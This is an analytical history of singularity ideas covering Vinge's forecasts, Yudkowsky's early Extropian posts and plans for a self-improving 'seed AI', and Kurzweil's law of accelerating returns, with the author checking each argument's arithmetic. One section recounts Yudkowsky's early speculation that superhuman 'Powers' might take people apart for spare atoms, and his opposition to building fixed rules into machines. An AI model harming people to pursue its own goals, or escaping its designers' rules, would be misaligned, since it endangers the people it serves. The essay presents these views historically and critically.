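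If the horizon were impenetrable, people could justify neither warnings nor promises about what lies beyond it. They could not say that extinction was more likely than universal health, so they would have no reason to steer towards either. Yet Vinge wanted people to steer, and wrote that they were free to set the initial conditions so that things turned out less badly. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which even a small push can start. His advice makes sense only if people can partly foresee the effects of their present choices, which is the weaker version of his claim. Under that version, people may promise cures if they can defend the conditions above.

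### The Age of Failed Dreams

In February 2007, Vinge gave a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages very long-term thinking. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. He said that events beyond it were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, so planning for the next few centuries made sense only on the assumption that it would not happen.

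He described a failure of software. Engineers would never learn to make full use of their hardware, and large projects would collapse more and more spectacularly. Customers would stop asking for faster chips, manufacturers would slow down, and research would stagnate. People would call these years the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts would wander their retirement homes asking where the singularity was.

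Vinge had already put the idea into a half-serious law, in notes that he added to the 1993 essay in 2003. In a later reprint with those notes, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, called the software problem the strongest argument against the singularity. His law says that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, E, rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

E = k log H

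where k is a constant. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount to E, so hardware a thousand times as powerful brings only three times the gain of hardware ten times as powerful. If H doubles every two years, E grows in a straight line and never takes off. Vinge did not say how to measure effectiveness, so the law is hard to test. It does show that exponential progress in chips would not by itself guarantee exponential progress in what computers can do.

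He then sketched three futures without a singularity. In one, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and fight the war they avoided before. In another, which he called the Golden Age, the population declines peacefully and everyone eventually has a high standard of living. The third, the Wheel of Time, is a long cycle of disasters and recoveries, and Vinge thought it much more plausible than the Golden Age. To improve humanity's odds, he recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth and research into longer lives, because he thought people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take more care of the distant future.

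The Golden Age would end much of the world's poverty, and the longevity research Vinge discusses might delay old age, both without a superhuman mind. The Golden Age would still fall outside the problem-solving sense of the singularity, partly because Vinge expected it to take a very long time.

### The date range in 2026

In 2003 Vinge reviewed his dates and found them reasonable. He died in 2024, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, six years before the end of his range. As of December 2026, four years remain. His range has held up better than Good's dates did, and the Age of Failed Dreams now looks unlikely, because software uses its hardware well enough to solve famous mathematical problems.

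Whether the singularity has already happened depends on the standard. In 2007 Vinge wrote of creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and superhuman results in mathematics alone do not meet that standard. Altman, who puts the singularity in the present, uses a looser one. Both views are compatible with Vinge's idea of a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years or decades, because he thought people might never agree on exactly when it began or ended. A "hard takeoff", which he expected to last perhaps less than 100 hours, would be easier to date.

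Vinge's date range covers only the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to happen some time in the next century. Even if his dates prove right, cures could therefore still be decades away.

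## The singularity as the answer to every problem: Yudkowsky and the Extropians

Vinge left open what minds greater than human would do for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded from Vinge's idea that if such minds could solve any problem far faster than people can, the best way to work on almost any problem was to create them first.

Yudkowsky came to this view very young. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library and reading the sentence about a place where extrapolation breaks down. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, in November 1996, he published the web page "Staring into the Singularity" at the age of 17.

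Yudkowsky (1996) announced his page about the singularity to the Extropians. According to *The Extropian Creed*, their movement grew up around the magazine *Extropy*, which Max More and T. O. Morrow launched in 1988 with a first issue of 50 copies, and the email list followed in 1991. The magazine covered life extension, machine intelligence and space exploration. Yudkowsky told the Extropians that his page explained why it was futile to discuss life after the singularity. The page also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

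### Hard only for a given mind

The argument began with a definition of smartness that Yudkowsky (1996) quoted to the list in *Re: Singularity-worship*. Smartness measures what a mind sees as obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. All of these depend on "semantic primitives", the ideas that a mind handles as single units. A child learning to read has to put three letters together to make "cat", while an adult sees the word at a glance and can think about the sentence.

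Yudkowsky imagined the same change happening to everything people know. He called this a "Perceptual Transcend", and admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds. The structures that one generation of minds has to build up would become the units with which the next generation thinks. Anything the earlier minds could have invented would be obvious to the later ones, who could take in all of human knowledge at a glance, as people take in a picture. He thought that engineers could achieve this fairly easily with enough computing power, and that one such step would amount to a singularity.

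On this view, a problem is hard only relative to a given level of intelligence, and a small increase in intelligence can turn an impossible problem into an obvious one. Yudkowsky applied this to the future in a message of 2 December 1996, in which he saw no use in discussing anything that would happen in a world with transhumans, his word for minds beyond the human level, because "They'll solve it in seconds."

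His evidence came from his own programming. While taking the antidepressant Prozac, which he said had switched off his creative abilities, he spent days on a program that kept crashing. It was meant to run Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. After he stopped taking the drug, he removed the bugs, simplified the program and doubled its speed in perhaps fifteen minutes. If "days" meant three eight-hour working days, he had become about a hundred times faster. He asked his readers to imagine that change magnified a few hundred times.

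The comparison is unfair to the earlier attempt, because by the later one he had a nearly finished program and days of experience with its faults. It still suggests that a modest change in a person's ability can make a very large difference to how long a task takes. But programming is an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can test each idea within seconds, whereas testing an idea for a malaria vaccine takes much longer.

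Yudkowsky used the claim to divide problems into two groups. People had to solve the "pre-Singularity" problems themselves, and he listed the nature of consciousness, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and the enhancement of human intelligence. "Post-Singularity" problems could wait for better minds. One was how to revive people frozen in the hope of future treatment. List members had been discussing what revival would cost, and Yudkowsky said it would cost nothing because all costs would effectively be zero after the singularity. He didn't explain why cleverer minds would make energy and materials free.

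Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, questioned whether intelligence could keep rising in the way this required. Sullivan (1996) borrowed an example from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems, which Yudkowsky had praised. Hofstadter describes a simple programming language, BlooP, and a stronger one, FlooP, which can express any calculation a computer can perform. A still stronger language, GlooP, probably cannot exist. Sullivan thought that people might be like FlooP. If so, greater minds would invent things that people could not invent in any practical length of time, but people could still understand them.

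Yudkowsky answered that an unaided person might need billions of years to simulate such a mind's thoughts, so the theoretical equivalence hardly mattered. He was right about invention, since people can't use a cure that would take them a billion years to find. But his own definition separates inventing from comprehending. He compared the difference to that between P and NP in computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems whose answers it can check quickly. If many practical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, people could benefit from greater minds and still understand what those minds had done.

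### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying also depended on an argument about goals. People do most things for the sake of something else. In his example, someone crosses a room to get a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. Such chains usually end in goals that come from evolution or upbringing, and Yudkowsky thought that evolution's goals had no justification at all. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself. He had not been able to work out what it was, but he thought a greater mind might, so the interim goal was to find it through the singularity.

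This has some appeal for a person who cannot decide between happiness and knowledge, and suspects that the right answer is neither, because such a mind could find out. But the advice is good only if someone is left to act on the answer. If the singularity killed everyone, the answer might come too late to help. There may also be no self-justifying goal to find, in which case people would have neglected their ordinary goals, such as stopping the itch, for nothing.

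Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to trust the new minds, which he called Powers. He thought a Power would question all its goals, arrive at the Meaning of Life and act ethically. He therefore opposed building fixed rules of conduct into machines, because the rules might backfire. In another message, he allowed that a Power might not be bound by the ethics it discovered, depending on how far it could redesign itself. But he thought any Power smart enough to seriously threaten humanity would be bound by those ethics.

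Sullivan asked how Yudkowsky could know that a Power would be ethical once it found the Meaning, when Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning was. Yudkowsky had written that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Sullivan replied, "I care." Another member, Hara Ra (1996), observed that replacing "Powers" with "God" turned the thread into theology.

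Sullivan's objection is serious for the problem-solving sense of the singularity. Good had assumed, as a condition, that the machine would be docile. In 1996 Yudkowsky replaced that condition with a prediction that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave well. If the prediction is wrong, a mind might be able to solve every human problem easily but have no interest in doing so.

### Infinity in four years

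The best-known passage in "Staring into the Singularity" is a short argument about speed, which the blogger Laurel Papworth reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Suppose that AI systems as able as human researchers take over, and that they run on the computers they improve. After two years their speed doubles. They can now do two years' thinking in one year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

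2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After n doublings, the researchers are 2ⁿ times as fast and 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed. If t is the number of years since they reached human equivalence, their speed at each doubling is therefore 4/(4 − t) times their initial speed. This is the same kind of hyperbola as von Foerster's population formula, and it becomes infinite at t = 4.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
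|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10th | about 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | about 2 minutes | about 1 million times |
| 30th | about a tenth of a second | about 1 billion times |

By the thirtieth doubling, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in a tenth of a second. The series assumes that this work takes only thinking time. If each two-year round instead consisted of 21 months of thought and three months of manufacture, only the thought might speed up. The thinking for all the rounds would still total no more than three and a half years, but each round would add three months of manufacture. Twenty doublings would then take about eight and a half years. Growth would still be extremely fast, but it would be close to an ordinary exponential, doubling every three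 months, and would not become infinite at any date.

The series also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one needed twice as much as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed and every doubling would take two years. The series reaches a finite date only if the work required grows more slowly than that. Finally, the argument assumes that faster hardware speeds up researchers in the same proportion, and that no physical limit stops the process.

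Robin Hanson, the economist who later organised the debate on Vinge's ideas, immediately objected that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two years of the researchers' own time. Lorrey (1996) quoted both objections in his own reply. Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was doubling, since memory was hardly getting faster and the industry was already close to saturation. He had a point about memory, but computing power went on growing exponentially for decades.

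Hal Finney (1996) pointed out that the series depends on whose time is being measured. If everyone came to think and live ten times as fast, he argued, progress would speed up tenfold by the clock but not at all in anyone's own experience. A patient who stayed at ordinary speed would see cures arrive quickly, but one who had sped up along with the researchers would feel that he waited as long as ever.

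Ten days after announcing his page, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, used the series to set a date for the singularity. He put the power of the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and that of computers of the time at 10¹², a gap of a factor of 100,000, or about 16.6 doublings. At 18 months each, these take 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. The halving series adds up to three years instead of four when the initial doubling time is 18 months, which puts the singularity at about 2025, the date he gave.

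The hardware forecast was good, since the largest supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2021. Computing power did not become infinite three years later, because a machine that matches the brain in operations per second is not necessarily as good as a human researcher. Hanson's first objection was therefore the one that mattered for the predicted date.

Yudkowsky did not rely much on the series himself. In the message that gave the 2025 date, he called the argument "totally implausible". He said it was too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish also grow exponentially but do not outweigh the world in four days, and also too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

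In September 1998 Hanson returned to the series and tested it against history. If progress in computing depended on the number of people working on it, the doubling time should have shrunk as the field grew. He thought it had not, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also did not expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. These objections count against the series less than they seem to, because twice as many researchers have to divide the work and often duplicate it, whereas one researcher who thinks twice as fast can follow the same line of thought in half the time.

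Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. His real claim was that once technology can improve intelligence, the human rate of progress is no longer a guide. He was also confident that with a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman AI within five years, and he thought the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

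His more careful model, in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), relates an AI's power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is its computing hardware, efficiency is how well its program uses that hardware, and together they determine its intelligence. A more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. As with Good's machine, the process takes off only if each gain leads to another at least as large.

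Yudkowsky developed this model in answer to Max More, who was sure that engineers would build human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become superintelligent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that all people have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that some universal bottleneck lies at the human level. He answered with an early form of his 2013 argument that people cannot redesign their own brains as an AI could redesign itself. He expected an AI to stall for a while below human intelligence and then quickly surpass it. But he conceded several times that More could be right, and that an AI might stay at the human level for years, with ten years as his upper limit.

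In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky returned to the idea that faster computers speed up the design of computers. He asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work on machines from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He thought the idea that the old machines would slow progress to its 1998 pace was badly mistaken. The halving series, by contrast, assumes that the pace of progress depends only on the speed of the computers.

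### The "Singularity-worship" thread

By December 1996, some Extropians were tired of talk about the singularity. Forste (1996) began the thread *Singularity-worship* by quoting Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member of the list, who hated the "silly meme" and complained that many Extropians regarded the singularity as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". Sandberg saw no more support for the idea than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and asked for a well-researched paper. Forste added that nobody agreed on what the singularity was, when it would happen or whether it would be good.

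Someone also wrote that the concept had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky quoted the remark without naming its author, and later said he believed it was Sandberg's. The claim that greater minds would solve everything in seconds could lead to passivity because a person who accepts it may see little point in working on anything now. Rogers (1996) described the singularity as an excuse to do nothing because "the Singularity will do it", and advised people to act as though it would never happen.

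Yudkowsky replied indignantly that he was urging people to make transhumans as soon as possible, and that he could not see how anyone got from that to inactivity. He told his critics that he had already published a guide to enhancing intelligence, and asked what they had done. He also argued that every objection came from a merely human mind, but this argument would count equally against his own case, which came from a human mind too.

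Peter McCluskey sided with Yudkowsky. He wrote that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile beings, and he found this highly motivating. Sandberg (1996) guessed that so much responsibility would instead frighten 95 per cent of people. But McCluskey admitted that the singularity made him more complacent about research into cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Leitl (1996) took this as proof that the harm was already done, because if the singularity came late, McCluskey would need a decent method of freezing and nobody would have developed one.

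Yudkowsky's plans for publicity gave the charge of cultishness some basis. He wanted to package the singularity as a meme, without the word "Extropian", and spread it to most of the human race. He suggested the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough". Sullivan thought the strong version of the singularity was more cultish than Extropian ideas in general, and asked how peasants in Bangladesh and Africa would respond.

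Forste made a different objection, that Yudkowsky's "measure of smartness" did not measure anything. He suspected that intelligence was a bundle of distinct skills, and compared it to the performance of computers, where even a desktop machine had no single score for its value. When someone asked him to improve a software system, he had to ask which aspect they cared about, because improving one usually made another worse.

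Yudkowsky answered that tests could measure particular skills. He thought that the SAT, the American college entrance test, measured the ability to trace single causal links, and that Rubik's Cube could probably measure visual thinking. He added that his new PowerCenter 120 computer beat his old Macintosh Plus, even without a general benchmark. This is fair, because one system can be better than another in every respect that matters even if no one combines the results into a single score.

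But Forste's point still weakens the claim about difficulty. If intelligence is a bundle of skills, a problem is hard relative to particular skills, and a mind could find some problems obvious while others stayed as hard as before. A machine that settled old mathematical conjectures in an afternoon might be no better than a person at running a clinical trial. To conclude that transhumans would solve everything, Yudkowsky had to assume that all the relevant skills would improve together.

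In August 1997, Yudkowsky conceded part of Sandberg's case, admitting in some bewilderment that the singularity could lead to passivity after all. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) told the list about a professor working on more efficient chickens who had read and liked "Staring into the Singularity", and wondered whether to retire because everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky told him that his work was useful now and would help the world reach the singularity by feeding more people, and the professor decided not to retire. Yudkowsky kept the idea and asked only how to present it so that this would not happen again.

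Yudkowsky could have given the professor a better answer. Even if a superintelligence were certain to end hunger in 2025, a better chicken in 1997 could feed people for the 28 years in between. The expected date of the singularity limits how long a present solution will be useful, but does not make it worthless.

Sandberg (1997) suggested another way to present the idea, based on the difference between passive optimists, who believe that things will get better, and dynamic optimists, who believe that people can make them better. He proposed telling people that their choices would affect what kind of singularity they got. A small elite might leave everybody else behind, or many new kinds of beings might appear.

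Sandberg sharpened his criticism in January 1999. He thought the idea became unhealthy when people both hoped for something very big in their own lifetimes and believed it was bound to happen. They could then dismiss any counterargument by saying that the new minds would be too clever for present reasoning to apply. Sandberg (1999) also complained that they treated a complex process, comparable to the Industrial Revolution, as a single indivisible thing. Someone who sees it that way has no reason to ask which problems it would solve first, or whether it would leave some unsolved.

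### From ending hunger to Apotheosis

The word "Singularitarian" was already in use on the list. Sandberg (1996), in *A new year, a new era*, joked that the pace of the year's discoveries made even a conservative like him feel like a Singularitarian. The word then meant someone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, redefined it to mean someone who acts to make a singularity more likely. In theory, this excluded the passive believers whom Sandberg had worried about, but Yudkowsky admitted that for the moment activism might consist "simply of waiting for something to do".

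He accepted a wide range of hopes among Singularitarians. The modest hope was that vastly faster economic progress would eliminate poverty and hunger. Some expected machines to turn the mass of the planet into tiny computers and copy every person into a private paradise. Others expected each person to become a Power with a network of universes of their own. Some followed Vinge and declined to predict anything.

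Yudkowsky thought all these people should probably divide their efforts in about the same way, but this does not follow. Someone who expects faster economic growth to end hunger might do best to work on crops, trade or energy. Creating a superhuman mind is the obvious priority only for someone who thinks such a mind is the main cause of everything else.

His own hope was Apotheosis, endless growth in mind and personality for every human being, without death. He also said he was on track to solve "quite literally, all the problems of the world", though he added that it could never be a promise. The problems he was working to end permanently included old age, pain and poverty, but also child abuse, cruelty, injustice, stupidity and tyranny. This claim is broader than the problem-solving sense needs, because it covers every problem rather than most, and several items on the list have more to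 do with how people treat one another than with a lack of knowledge.

Yudkowsky supported his demand for speed with the figure of 150,000 deaths a day. At that rate, a singularity that ended death would save about 55 million lives for each year sooner it came. But haste might also make it go wrong. Those 55 million lives are about 0.9 per cent of the roughly six billion people alive in 2000. If a failed singularity killed everyone, arriving a year earlier would save lives on balance only if it raised the risk of failure by less than about 0.9 percentage points. This calculation ignores future generations, whose loss would strengthen the case for caution.

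He would have answered that delay was dangerous too. He thought that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people could only choose which came first, and that a superintelligence might at least have a conscience. He also argued that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, people might still share the goal of creating one, because dying while creating something better was less pointless than dying of old age. Someone who wants a singularity to cure diseases has no reason to agree.

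### A deadline for a plan

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined success as the existence of a single transhuman mind strong enough to avert disasters and carry on from there. It defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. A war that killed billions but left some survivors would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

The plan relied on a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and overtake them through recursive self-improvement. Volunteers would develop its basic design openly, as programmers had done with Linux. Companies would use early versions to write and debug software more cheaply, and their profits would pay for further improvements. A new charity, the Singularity Institute, would support the work with one or two full-time developers at first and later perhaps a couple of dozen staff.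 Once the AI was intelligent enough, it would decide for itself what to do next.

Yudkowsky wanted the project finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as a deadline, not a forecast, because he expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could destroy humanity and thought the AI had to come first. He still opposed any ban or regulation of nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists, and that regulators would go on to restrict AI as well.

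Neither the AI nor the nanotechnological war had arrived by 2010, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the urgency as well as the technology. The war's absence matters more for his argument, because his case for rushing depended on the war coming first otherwise. Without that danger, spending more years on making the AI safe would have done much less harm than he believed.

The plan changed quickly. After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete. He now thought that a private team might be able to build the seed AI with fewer resources and without a whole industry behind it.

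### Second thoughts

Yudkowsky began to doubt the goodwill of the Powers before he began to doubt that they would arrive. In September 1998 he wrote that he had got "large chunks" of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since efficiency might require it. He also noticed that his old conclusion, that he would survive and become a Power himself, had been suspiciously close to what he wanted.

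This did not change his plans. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would be much the same whether the probabilities of such outcomes were 0 per cent or 90 per cent. Someone whose aim was to cure diseases would care a great deal about that difference. So by 1998, solving people's problems was no longer his reason for pursuing the singularity, although the hope that it would do so returned strongly in the *Principles* of 2000.

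In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be extremely ethical, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would include kindness. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something designers had to build into the machine. This moved him closer to Good's view and further from his own 1996 claim that a Power would arrive at ethics unaided.

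He later rejected his early writings much more fully. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he called his former position folly and said he could not stand reading his old work. He eventually declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete, which covers "Staring into the Singularity", the *Principles* and the *Plan*. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but stopped calling it a "singularity", because the word had lost its narrow meaning and acquired unsavoury connotations. He added that the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law, the trend of steadily more powerful computers on which his halving series had depended.

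## The singularity as accelerating technology: Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose early products included a machine that read print aloud for blind people. In the 1970s he began to study trends in technology, because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. His idea of the singularity grew out of this forecasting. Good and Vinge based their ideas on a mind cleverer than any person, whereas Kurzweil based his on the speed at which technology as a whole improves.

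Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He called this period neither utopian nor dystopian. Growth would remain finite but would look almost vertical to people without enhanced brains. Solving practical problems is not part of this definition, but Kurzweil also expected people to overcome "age-old human problems", and the book's jacket summary includes an end to illness, ageing, pollution, hunger and poverty.

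### Why each advance should speed up the next

Kurzweil developed his theory, the law of accelerating returns, in the 1990s, around the time of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and explained it at length in a 2001 essay of the same name as the theory. His main idea is that people use the best tools they have to make better ones. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers designed new computers on existing ones. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil treated biological evolution as an earlier part of the same process, because DNA and then brains made later changes faster.

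The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* contains a simple model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computers, N, which itself grows exponentially as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, and the solution is

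W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

where W₀ is a constant. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. The 2001 essay has a mistake at this step. Its formula has t² in the exponent, which gives faster growth than an ordinary exponential but much slower growth than a double one.

A double exponential stays finite at every date. Kurzweil noted that knowledge would become infinite at a finite date if its growth rate were proportional to its square, as in the simplest version of von Foerster's population formula. He rejected this possibility because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

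The model assumes that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. If discoveries instead get harder in proportion to how much people already know, then dW/dt = c₂V/W, which equals the constant c₁c₂, and knowledge grows linearly. Kurzweil thought his assumption was cautious, because improvements in circuits, wiring and software multiply one another's effects.

Kurzweil had evidence of acceleration in computing, but no comparable data series for cured diseases. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

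### Twenty thousand years in one century

Kurzweil thought most forecasters went wrong by expecting progress to continue at its present rate. He described one of his favourite counterexamples, the Human Genome Project, to Fortune. Seven years into a 15-year plan, scientists had finished only 1 per cent of the work, and critics thought they would fail. But if the completed share doubles every year, seven more years are enough to take it from 1 per cent to 128 per cent.

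He applied the same reasoning to technology as a whole, and estimated that its rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year, the rate is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. His total for the century fits a count in which each decade runs throughout at the rate it reaches at its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

This method also gives his figure of a century of progress in 25 years, since 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. It overstates the total, because the rate is lower for most of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the sum becomes

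∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,760 years

| Calendar years after 2000 | Progress, using each decade's final rate | Progress, with a smooth rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 14 years |
| 25 | 100 years | 67 years |
| 50 | 620 years | 447 years |
| 100 | 20,460 years | 14,760 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the method of counting. In the notes to his 2005 book, Kurzweil supported his doubling time with the number of years each new communications technology took to reach a quarter of the American population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. Between the mobile phone and the Web, this adoption time fell by 7.4 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in about nine years.

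Between radio and the Web, however, the average fall was only 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate the time halves in about 43 years, and the twenty-first century would bring roughly 250 years of progress instead of 20,000. Kurzweil used the higher rate because the decline had been speeding up, but that rate depends on a single pair of inventions, and the Web spread quickly partly because it used computers and telephone lines that people already had.

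On Kurzweil's assumptions, people made between 79 and 116 years of progress from 2000 to the end of 2026, compared with about 20 in the entire twentieth century. That might be a fair description of computing, but not of health. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 to 77 years during the twentieth century, and by 2024 it had risen only to about 79. This is partly because most of the possible gain from saving children's lives had already happened, which is a good example of progress becoming harder after the easier gains.

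### S-curves and the choice of events

Exponential growth usually stops. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food and space, so their numbers follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Kurzweil accepted that each method of building computers follows such a curve, but he argued that engineers move to a new method when the old one reaches its limit. They had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected them to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 and to build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes.

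This is a good reply for computing, where the pattern had already repeated four times, but it holds only if a better method exists. Passenger jets cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor. The law of accelerating returns can't be used to predict whether medicine will develop like computing or like air travel.

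Kurzweil's broadest evidence was a chart that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. For each major event, it plots how long ago the event happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the Web.

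To answer the objection that he chose the events himself, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped events from such lists into 28 milestones and got a similar result.

This shows that Kurzweil did not pick the events to suit his theory, but the lists may all share a bias, because people know recent history in more detail and include more of it. Suppose someone lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and on Kurzweil's chart they form a straight line. A scholar who made such a list in 1600 would have drawn the same line, with progress apparently speeding up towards 1600.

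Kurzweil also wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart.

### Drexler's assemblers

Kurzweil's account of material abundance depends on nanotechnology, because faster computers alone do not feed or house anyone. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the idea of nanotechnology famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler began by observing that atoms can form soil, air and water or, arranged differently, ripe strawberries. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he similarly describes illness as molecules in the body becoming disordered. If people could put atoms exactly where they wanted them, they could use the same technology to make goods and to repair bodies.

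The machine that would do this is an assembler, a molecular device that builds objects with atom-by-atom precision. According to the abstract of Drexler's later edition, assemblers that can copy themselves will be able to build almost anything from common raw materials. If each assembler copied itself once a day, one assembler would become more than a billion in 30 days. With that many assemblers, the price of an object could fall close to the cost of its materials, energy and design.

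*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's own warning that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that assemblers could work at all, arguing that their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms.

Drexler's best evidence is that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins. The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can build precisely. But it works in water and uses about twenty kinds of ready-made parts, so it does not prove that a machine could build a solar panel from loose atoms. Nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by December 2026.

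Drexler also wrote about the dangers. In his review of the book, Frauenfelder mentioned new plagues and "gray goo", a mass of self-copying machines that consumes everything it touches. The press covered both the dangers and the benefits. Fourmilab's *Radical Abundance* recalls speculation about robots in the bloodstream and an economy without scarcity. Kurzweil mainly added a timetable based on his curves.

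### Five problems and three technologies

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By robotics he mainly meant human-level AI.

Kurzweil expected genetics to deal with disease. He saw illness as a fault in the body's information processes, which people could learn to reprogram. They would switch off harmful genes with RNA interference, which blocks the messenger RNA used to make a gene's protein. Gene therapy would add useful genes, and doctors would turn a patient's skin cells into young heart cells. He expected this revolution to peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases.

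Genetics would also slow ageing, and nanotechnology would then reverse it. Robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, would destroy germs, clear away debris and correct errors in DNA. Kurzweil described a plan of three "bridges" for people his age. They would use existing medicine to stay healthy until biotechnology matured, and biotechnology to survive until nanotechnology did. He was following the plan himself and took 250 supplement pills a day.

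Kurzweil also saw nanotechnology as the answer to poverty. He predicted that in the 2020s table-top factories would make almost any product from cheap materials. He added that information technologies start out expensive and unreliable and end up good and almost free. He counted drugs among them, and pointed out that the price of AIDS treatment had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient a year to about $100 in poor countries. That fall helped many people, but it is weak evidence for his law, because it came largely from price negotiations and competition among generic drug makers.

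Kurzweil's proposed source of energy was sunlight. About 10¹⁷ watts reach the Earth, and he expected the world to need 3 × 10¹³ watts in 2030, which is 0.03 per cent of that. Molecular manufacturing would make solar panels for perhaps a penny per square metre, and fuel cells would store the energy.

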